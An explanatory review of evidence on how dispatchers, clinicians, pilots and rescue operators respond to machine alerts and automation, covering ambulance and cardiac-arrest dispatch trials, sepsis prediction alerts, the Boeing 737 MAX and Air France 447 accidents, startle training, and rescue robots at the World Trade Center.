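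*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 relevant studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven developed a model from past records without testing it on independent data. Only two were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the newer of the two trials, which took place at dispatch centres in Uppsala and Västmanland in Sweden. It covered moments when an ambulance became free and at least two adults with low-priority problems were waiting. The dispatcher selected these patients on the screen and pressed a button. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient with the highest score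 from a machine-learning model, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and chose which patient would get the ambulance.

Ambulance crews later recorded each patient's vital signs without knowing whether the dispatcher had seen any advice. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst signs, or if there was a tie. Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the advice and 62.5% without it, or about one more correct choice in every 17. The difference only just reached statistical significance. The researchers stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because the results were needed for a doctoral thesis. Vital signs on arrival don't show whether more patients recovered.

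Still, the dispatchers seem to have used most of what the model could offer. In a simulation before the trial, the model alone picked the right patient 70.3% of the time. Its advice was easy to use because it answered a question the dispatcher had just asked, and following it took no extra resources, since the ambulance had to go to somebody. Dispatchers also left out cases in which distance or conditions at the scene would determine who got the ambulance, so they had few good reasons to overrule the model. However, the shortages were mild, as the centres typically kept an ambulance in reserve for urgent calls. The result may not hold after a bombing or a train crash.

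A trial in Istanbul reported much larger effects. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, describes randomly assigning 18,000 adults to AI-supported triage or to one of two conventional methods for deciding how urgently each patient needed care. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the AI than with the Manchester Triage System, one of the conventional methods, and 4.42% of patients had complications, compared with 10.25%.

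That is a lot to expect from a change in how staff sort patients. If the published margin of error comes from a simple comparison of equal groups, about 6% of the Manchester group must have died before leaving the department, which would be extremely high for ordinary adult patients. Other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on its result.

### Recognising cardiac arrest over the phone

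The older dispatch trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, the software estimated the probability that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a threshold, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert on the main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they heeded it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle immediately.

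The model processed 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of those it flagged. They then excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started CPR. This left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
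| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, even though the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers.

The trial's design explains part of this. It included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without an alert. Alerts could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had chosen the trial's size to detect a difference of 10. Dispatchers missed 6.9% of the arrests with an alert and 9.5% without one. The alerts may have prevented about a quarter of the misses, but the trial was too small to establish whether they did.

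The lack of any gain in speed is harder to attribute to the design. When the alert was shown, dispatchers recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with about 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden. They apparently kept questioning the caller until they were satisfied. In 22 cases they never recognised the arrest, despite a correct alert.

Dispatchers had reason to be wary of the alerts, because 82% of those shown to them were false. When dispatchers suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 56% of the time. The 2,581 calls assigned to show an alert came to about five a day for the whole centre, so false alerts did not overwhelm dispatchers, but each dispatcher may have seen too few alerts to learn how much weight to give them. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*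 (2025) points out. Blomberg and colleagues think they should have trained dispatchers more. The trial did not measure why dispatchers acted as they did, so all of these explanations are partly guesswork.

If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests across both groups, but they would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. A city with spare ambulances might accept this, since it would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%, but during a shortage it could delay help for someone else. Fewer extra ambulances might be needed if the alert prompted the dispatcher to ask one more question about the patient's breathing before sending anyone.

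### Sepsis alerts and what doctors already know

Hospitals have more experience with alerts for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs can be hard to tell from those of other illnesses. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, an electronic health records company. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

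*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of this model on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The researchers set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged then developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original version. For every case that began within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts.

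The right threshold also varied, from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. A score of 30 would have triggered an alert at the University of Michigan but not at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a nurse who moved between them would have to relearn what the score meant. The study did not test whether the new version saved lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

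That original version did badly when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly. Epic had reported better results. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that the company's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the start of sepsis differently, using billing codes.

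The timing matters because a model can score well by detecting that doctors are already worried, and a correct alert can be useless if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. The original version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that that version's performance fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These percentages appear to measure how well the model ranked patients, in which case guessing would score 50%.

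### Did answering the alert save lives?

Clinicians respond to TREWS, a sepsis detection system developed at Johns Hopkins University, much more often than to other alert systems. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, studied it at five hospitals over two years. TREWS flagged 82% of patients with sepsis, and clinicians entered a judgement on 89% of the patients it flagged. Users of other systems typically respond to 6% to 45% of alerts.

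Their judgements fit the four possible outcomes of machine advice. The approximate figures in the table are derived from the study's totals.

| | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician dismissed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis (about 7,600) | 5,388 (71%) | About 2,200 (29%) |
| Patient did not have sepsis (about 20,700) | About 5,260 (25%) | About 15,400 (75%) |

Clinicians could tell many of the correct sepsis alerts from the false ones, but they appear to have dismissed thousands of correct alerts and accepted thousands of false ones. Some of these may not have been errors, because the researchers determined afterwards, from the records, which patients had sepsis. A doctor could correctly dismiss an alert at noon for a patient who developed sepsis that evening.

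A separate study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

This does not by itself show that the alert helped, because clinicians chose which alerts to confirm. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert if a patient with sepsis lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. Such patients may be more likely to die regardless of the alert.

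Suppose that an alert has no effect on 1,000 patients with sepsis. Of these, 600 have obvious symptoms and a 12% risk of dying, while 400 have confusing symptoms and a 22% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for the obvious cases and 40% of those for the confusing ones. About 14.5% of the patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed then die, compared with 18.7% of the others. The alert therefore seems to have reduced mortality by 4.2 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

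Adjustment can remove some of this bias, but only for differences that appear in the records. It can't account for how ill a patient looked to the nurse, or for a doctor who had already decided to give antibiotics and confirmed the alert while ordering them. A quiet shift could also lead staff to both answer the alert quickly and give better care.

Researchers can avoid grouping patients by how the doctor responded to the software if they compare all patients before and after a hospital introduces it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for 6,217 patients in two emergency departments in San Diego and found lower mortality afterwards, but care may have been improving anyway. A 2026 review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, describes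 another hospital alert whose before-and-after estimate looked favourable, although a comparison with a control group could not rule out that the alert had no effect.

Randomised trials provide better evidence and suggest that alerts can speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes two in emergency departments. In Thailand, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% without it, although the median time fell by only four minutes. In the other trial, of 598 patients, the software displayed a warning in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours with standard care, and patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. However,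 the review of causal evidence includes a randomised trial that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

Newer trials are building randomisation into the record system. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (2026) describes a trial in several hospitals in which some clinicians receive an alert suggesting a different fluid when they order saline for a particular group of sepsis patients. As in the Swedish trial, the advice appears while the clinician is making the relevant decision.

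### Why clinicians act on some alerts and dismiss others

In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. None fully understood how its model worked, and some wrongly thought it just checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. They did not see this as a problem. They trusted the system because they had watched it work on different patients, heard colleagues recommend it, or read about how its developers tested it.

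The clinicians did want to be able to check an alert at the bedside. One emergency doctor said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see". After early feedback, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This probably made clinicians more willing to accept its alerts, but it also reduced the advance warning that makes prediction valuable. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial evidence, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. A hospital could routinely provide the second kind of evidence by telling clinicians what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed.

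Responsibility also affected how they used the system. They called it a "second pair of eyes", but considered the diagnosis their own and said they would overrule the system if they disagreed with it. Some worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, or that regulators would use the alerts to impose treatment against a doctor's judgement. These are the views of 20 people at one hospital where the system was already popular, and Henry and colleagues did not test whether responsibility changed anyone's decisions. The trial that notified a pharmacist suggests that it might, because the notification gave a second person a reason to make sure the antibiotics arrived. But the trial tested the warning and the notification together, so it can't show which of them helped.

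The evidence for the effect of alarm load is stronger. In the five-hospital study of TREWS, clinicians were less likely to respond within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. During evening and night shifts, they were also more likely to dismiss alerts about patients who really had sepsis. The researchers suggest that busy staff may have found it quicker to dismiss an alert than to confirm it and complete the documentation. If so, time pressure caused disuse, as the theory about defaults predicts when a system takes extra work to use.

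Emergency department staff were an exception. Although they work under pressure, they were more likely than others to respond promptly to TREWS. They also saw more of its alerts, used the record system more continuously and knew less about each patient. A heavy workload may therefore encourage people to use software that fits into their work, while many extra alerts discourage them.

### The same alerts before and during the first Covid wave

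The pandemic let researchers observe one system in both ordinary and emergency conditions. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) calculated how many alerts the original Epic sepsis model would generate with the same threshold at every hospital and at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first Covid case.

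| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% | 23% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many healthier patients and would by itself have raised the share of patients with alerts. But the cancellations can't explain why the total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. The remaining patients were sicker. A ward with 20 patients would have gone from about two alerts a day to four or five, while its staff were also dealing with a new disease.

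The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. Whether this was right depends on how many of the alerts were useful, but the study did not measure the model's accuracy. Even a correct alert might not have helped, because hospitals had designed their sepsis response mainly for bacterial infections, which need antibiotics. But the pause also removed warnings about the patients who did have bacterial sepsis.

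The study shows that an emergency can more than double a system's alert rate within weeks without any change to the software. It counted only alerts, so it does not show how staff responded to them. Researchers could have used records of staff decisions to test whether nurses began to ignore good alerts along with bad ones, and how long they took to trust the system again after the wave had passed.

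## Aircraft emergencies and disaster rescue robots

When a faulty sensor sets off several alarms just after take-off, pilots cannot pause them as the University of Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts when there were too many. Manufacturers therefore have to predict, before an aircraft carries passengers, how crews will respond to a failure. Boeing tested its predictions for the 737 MAX in a simulator but left out most of the alarms that would accompany the real failure.

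### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. If that angle becomes too steep, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), rule-based software that lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

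MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Pilots were therefore on the loop, but each intervention might last only a few seconds. To stop MCAS for good, they had to use two cutout switches, part of the emergency procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

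The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), lists four of Boeing's assumptions about what pilots would do if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately relieve the extra force on the controls, and that they would follow memorised procedures. These assumptions were consistent with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

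Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as a malfunctioning MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the safety requirements would be.

The simulator moved the stabiliser directly, without reproducing the fault that might cause the movement. In both later accidents, a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor caused the movement and also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall. The captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, and each difference triggered its own alert. The pilots had to decide which problem to deal with first while the stabiliser kept pushing the nose down.

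| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several automatic movements, then used the cutout switches. The captain switched the system back on once, and the problem returned | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few | All 189 people on board died |
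| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Countered two movements, the first only partly, then apparently used the cutout switches. The electric controls were apparently on again shortly before the crash | All 157 people on board died |

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and even the crew that landed safely noticed the pattern only after several movements. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would respond in time.

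It is less certain that the alerts caused the delay, because the NTSB did not compare crews who faced the same failure with and without the alerts. The way the stabiliser moved may also have misled the pilots. Boeing expected pilots to recognise *continuous* movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS stopped when they intervened and started again later. On Lion Air 610, it moved the stabiliser about once every 18 seconds on average, so the crew might have thought each correction had solved the problem. Experimenters could separate these explanations by testing crews with continuous and intermittent stabiliser movement, each with and without the alerts.

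Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and the pilots had to keep pulling back. The new text may have helped them identify the failure, but it did not solve the problem of recovering an aircraft already badly out of trim.

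#### Changes to certification

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The board wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to redesign the aircraft, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing such assumptions. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

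Boeing had developed an MCAS software update by the time the NTSB published its report. The update could prevent a repeat of this failure, but it would not address whether the assumptions about pilots were sound for other systems. In a press release, the NTSB described a "gap" between the assumptions and the crews' experience, and said it had left the analysis of the pilots' actions to the accident investigators.

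The NTSB also recommended diagnostic systems that would show pilots which action to take first. These could help a crew facing six alerts with one cause, but a wrong diagnosis could make errors of commission more likely.

### Air France 447

Unlike MCAS, which kept acting until pilots stopped it, the automation on Air France 447 disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers detected inconsistent readings.

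The timeline comes from the final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds briefly twice |
| 02:10:16 | The other co-pilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 02:10:36 | The airspeed on the left-hand display becomes valid again |
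| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and continues to raise the nose |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns. Seconds later, the warning stops, although the aircraft is stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 02:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the warning starts again |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the ocean |

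The pilots had to lower the nose to recover from the stall, but the pilot flying mostly raised it. None of the three pilots ever said that the aircraft was stalling, although the stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The whole sequence lasted less than four and a half minutes, and everyone on board died.

#### Why the warning failed

The stall warning depended on the angle of attack, but the computers treated that measurement as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning could therefore stop as the stall got worse and start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. A pilot who used it to judge whether a correction was working would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The BEA found that on at least two occasions the pilot appeared to respond to the renewed warning by raising the nose, which silenced it.

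Another display may have encouraged the same mistake. The flight director's bars show where the pilot should point the nose. They disappeared when the speed readings failed, but later returned and at times indicated that he should raise the nose. If the pilot followed them, he relied too much on one automated system while rejecting a correct warning from another. The investigators could not establish whether he did, because he never explained what he was trying to do. He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he told his colleagues, "I have the impression we have speed."

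A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The central display showed many messages about disconnected systems, but none about unreliable airspeed readings. The co-pilot who read the messages out was looking for a diagnosis when he needed to watch the flight path.

The BEA also examined earlier flights that had lost airspeed readings and landed safely. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning on those flights were surprised by it and thought it irrelevant. None carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. These responses are stronger evidence of a general problem than the accident alone, because they include crews who survived. The manufacturer, airline and authorities had considered the risk under control, partly because a procedure existed and the earlier flights had not deviated far from their flight paths.

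Air France had trained both co-pilots for unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but that exercise was at low altitude and did not produce the stream of messages they later saw. They had also practised stalls at low altitude, when they knew a warning was coming. They had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely or never practised, as Bainbridge's argument about taking over from automation would predict.

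The aviation authorities had classed the loss of airspeed information as "major", and Boeing later gave an MCAS malfunction the same rating. The BEA concluded in 2012 that the accident did not support the assumptions about crews behind the authorities' rating. Boeing changed the MCAS design in March 2016, re-evaluated the hazard with pilots in a simulator, and kept its rating. The NTSB compared the accidents in 2019.

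### What startle does to pilots

The BEA attributed the pilot's first, excessive pull on the controls partly to startle, the sudden physical and emotional reaction to something threatening. Surprise, by contrast, comes from an event that does not match what a person expected. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both on 26 professional pilots in a moving simulator.

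Each pilot flew eight scenarios alone, including an engine failure, a lightning strike, a false stall alarm and two normal flights. While flying, they listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. After each scenario, they rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

Pilots took about 49 milliseconds longer to answer for each extra point on the startle scale. Surprise did not significantly slow their answers, and neither startle nor surprise significantly affected accuracy. After adjustment for the pilots' ratings, the engine failure slowed answers by about 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, which is more than the estimated effect of moving from the bottom to the top of the startle scale.

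The lightning strike was the most startling event on average, but pilots answered about as quickly as they did during a normal take-off. The lightning required no action, whereas an engine failure required them to keep correcting the aircraft's path. The false stall alarm slowed them for longer, possibly because it kept sounding. The work an emergency creates therefore seems to slow pilots more than the initial startle does.

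It is also unclear whether startle made pilots struggle or whether struggling made them remember an event as more startling, because they rated their reactions afterwards. In a 2025 laboratory experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, startle did not impair performance on a cognitive task and slightly improved it under a high mental load. Chen and colleagues suggest that people can compensate more easily when there is no real threat, but their own participants were not in danger either.

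A delay of a few hundredths of a second cannot explain why three pilots failed to identify a stall for several minutes. The BEA similarly described the pilot's first reaction as fairly easy to understand but his continued nose-up inputs as much harder to explain.

### Training pilots for surprise

The BEA recommended regular practice in handling and recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. European and American regulators have since added startle and surprise to the rules for training pilots to recover from a loss of control. Several research groups have tested ways of teaching this, with mixed results.

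The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator test by Gillen in which ten crews with targeted training and ten without it flew a low-altitude emergency. The trained crews averaged 3.70, above the FAA's standard for airline pilots, and the untrained crews averaged 2.60, below it. Every crew eventually recovered, so the test shows that the trained crews handled the emergency better, but not that the training prevented crashes.

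*Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* describes a short mental routine called Aviate, Breathe, Check, in which pilots first fly the aircraft, then calm themselves, then investigate. The researchers made it shorter than an earlier routine because pilots sometimes found that one distracting. They compared 13 airline pilots who learned the new routine with 12 in a control group, and found no significant effect on flying performance, stress or mental effort. With so few pilots, they could have missed a moderate benefit.

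Pilots themselves are more enthusiastic. *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots about a similar routine, the Reset Method, which they used at work. According to Blundell and colleagues, 87% felt better prepared and 39% had used it in real situations, but the survey did not measure whether these pilots made better decisions. Some said they had not used the method because they felt an urge to act quickly, which is the reaction it is meant to control. Others found it hard to fit into an emergency landing or a sudden loss of control, when even a short routine uses time the crew may need.

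### Rescue robots at the World Trade Center

Researchers had their first opportunity to study people and robots in a real rescue after the attack of 11 September 2001. Casper and Murphy (2003) analysed the data in *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response*. Operators steered the robots by remote control and searched the video for survivors, remains and ways into the basement. The robots gave no advice, unlike the evacuation robot that led volunteers through smoke.

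Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, describes how her team recorded the robots' video on each run, although someone taped over the first two. The police did not allow the researchers to film the surroundings, so the tapes show what appeared on the screen but not where the operators were looking. Murphy also led one of the robot teams, so she knew the work firsthand but was partly assessing her own group.

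Most of the robots were about the size of a shoebox, with tracks, a camera and a cable. Rescue teams called them out eight times between 11 and 21 September but used them on only four of those occasions. Searches of gaps in the rubble lasted less than seven minutes on average. During one 12-hour shift, operators spent 13 minutes searching and most of the rest of the time waiting.

Earlier exercises had produced different findings because the robots searched rooms in standing buildings, where there was much more space to cover. At the World Trade Center, operators had to be ready to start quickly after hours of waiting. Rescuers walked away several times when a robot took too long to set up, so the teams began keeping the robots switched on, which let them send back pictures in under two minutes.

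#### What operators did and missed

Something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run. Operators of the smaller robots spent about 10% of the time adjusting the headlights, even though they knew the camera would automatically cancel out the change. They told the researchers they were trying anything to get a better view. For almost 9% of the time, the robot was stuck on rubble or in the wrong shape for the terrain.

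More seriously, people missed human remains that were visible on the screen. In one view that contained three sets, rescue workers at the site identified one, and firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they reviewed the tape later. Murphy attributes such misses partly to fatigue, but the Florida reviewers were also away from the danger and under less time pressure. An error rate is impossible to calculate because nobody knows how many other remains the teams missed.

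Rubble is also hard to interpret from a camera a few centimetres above the ground. *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*, by CRASAR, the rescue robotics centre that coordinated the teams, compares this to seeing the world as a ferret or meerkat would. It likens a second viewer to a passenger who looks for an address while the driver deals with traffic.

### Does a second person help?

The robots already needed a second person to manage the cable, which tangled easily. More than twice a minute, that person pulled the cable or used it to help the robot over obstacles. Later field exercises suggested that a partner could also help the operator understand what the camera was showing.

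Burke (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, analysed what five robot operators said during a disaster-response exercise in Florida. The operators asked teammates for help when they had trouble building or maintaining situation awareness. The teams compared the video with what they already knew about the site and planned where to search. The operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than steering it. Burke concluded that searching with a robot was a job for a team rather than one person.

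Burke and Murphy reported in another 2004 paper that operators who talked more with their partners about the surroundings, the robot's position and the search plan seemed to develop a better shared understanding. This is a plausible benefit of working in pairs, but some operators may have talked more because they already understood the scene better. To measure how much the second person contributes, researchers would need to randomly assign similar operators to work alone or in pairs, then count the victims they find and the objects they mistake for victims.

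The World Trade Center tape gives another reason for caution about relying on a second viewer. Several rescue workers repeatedly watched the view with three sets of remains, and all missed the same two. If two viewers each had an independent 40% chance of missing something, both would miss it only 16% of the time. But a second viewer adds much less if dust hides the object from both, or if one person's interpretation influences the other's. A partner who watches from the start may be better at tracking the robot's position than at spotting a body that looks like rubble.

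Murphy recommended that robots record their video for later review and that software enhance the picture or highlight areas worth a closer look. Researchers had demonstrated highlighting software at a fire training academy a year before the attack. It looked for movement, heat, skin colour and changes in colour. In New York, however, the rubble was so hot that thermal cameras were useless, and grey dust covered almost everything. The software was not available for the robots used there, so it was not tested in those conditions.

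When Murphy published her account, none of the federal rescue teams had its own robots. Her centre was giving them awareness training and arranging to accompany them to disasters. In *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, Burke, Murphy and colleagues argued that researchers should measure how well the people and robot perform together. For a search team, that would mean measuring both how quickly the robot crosses rubble and how often the people watching its video find someone who is there.
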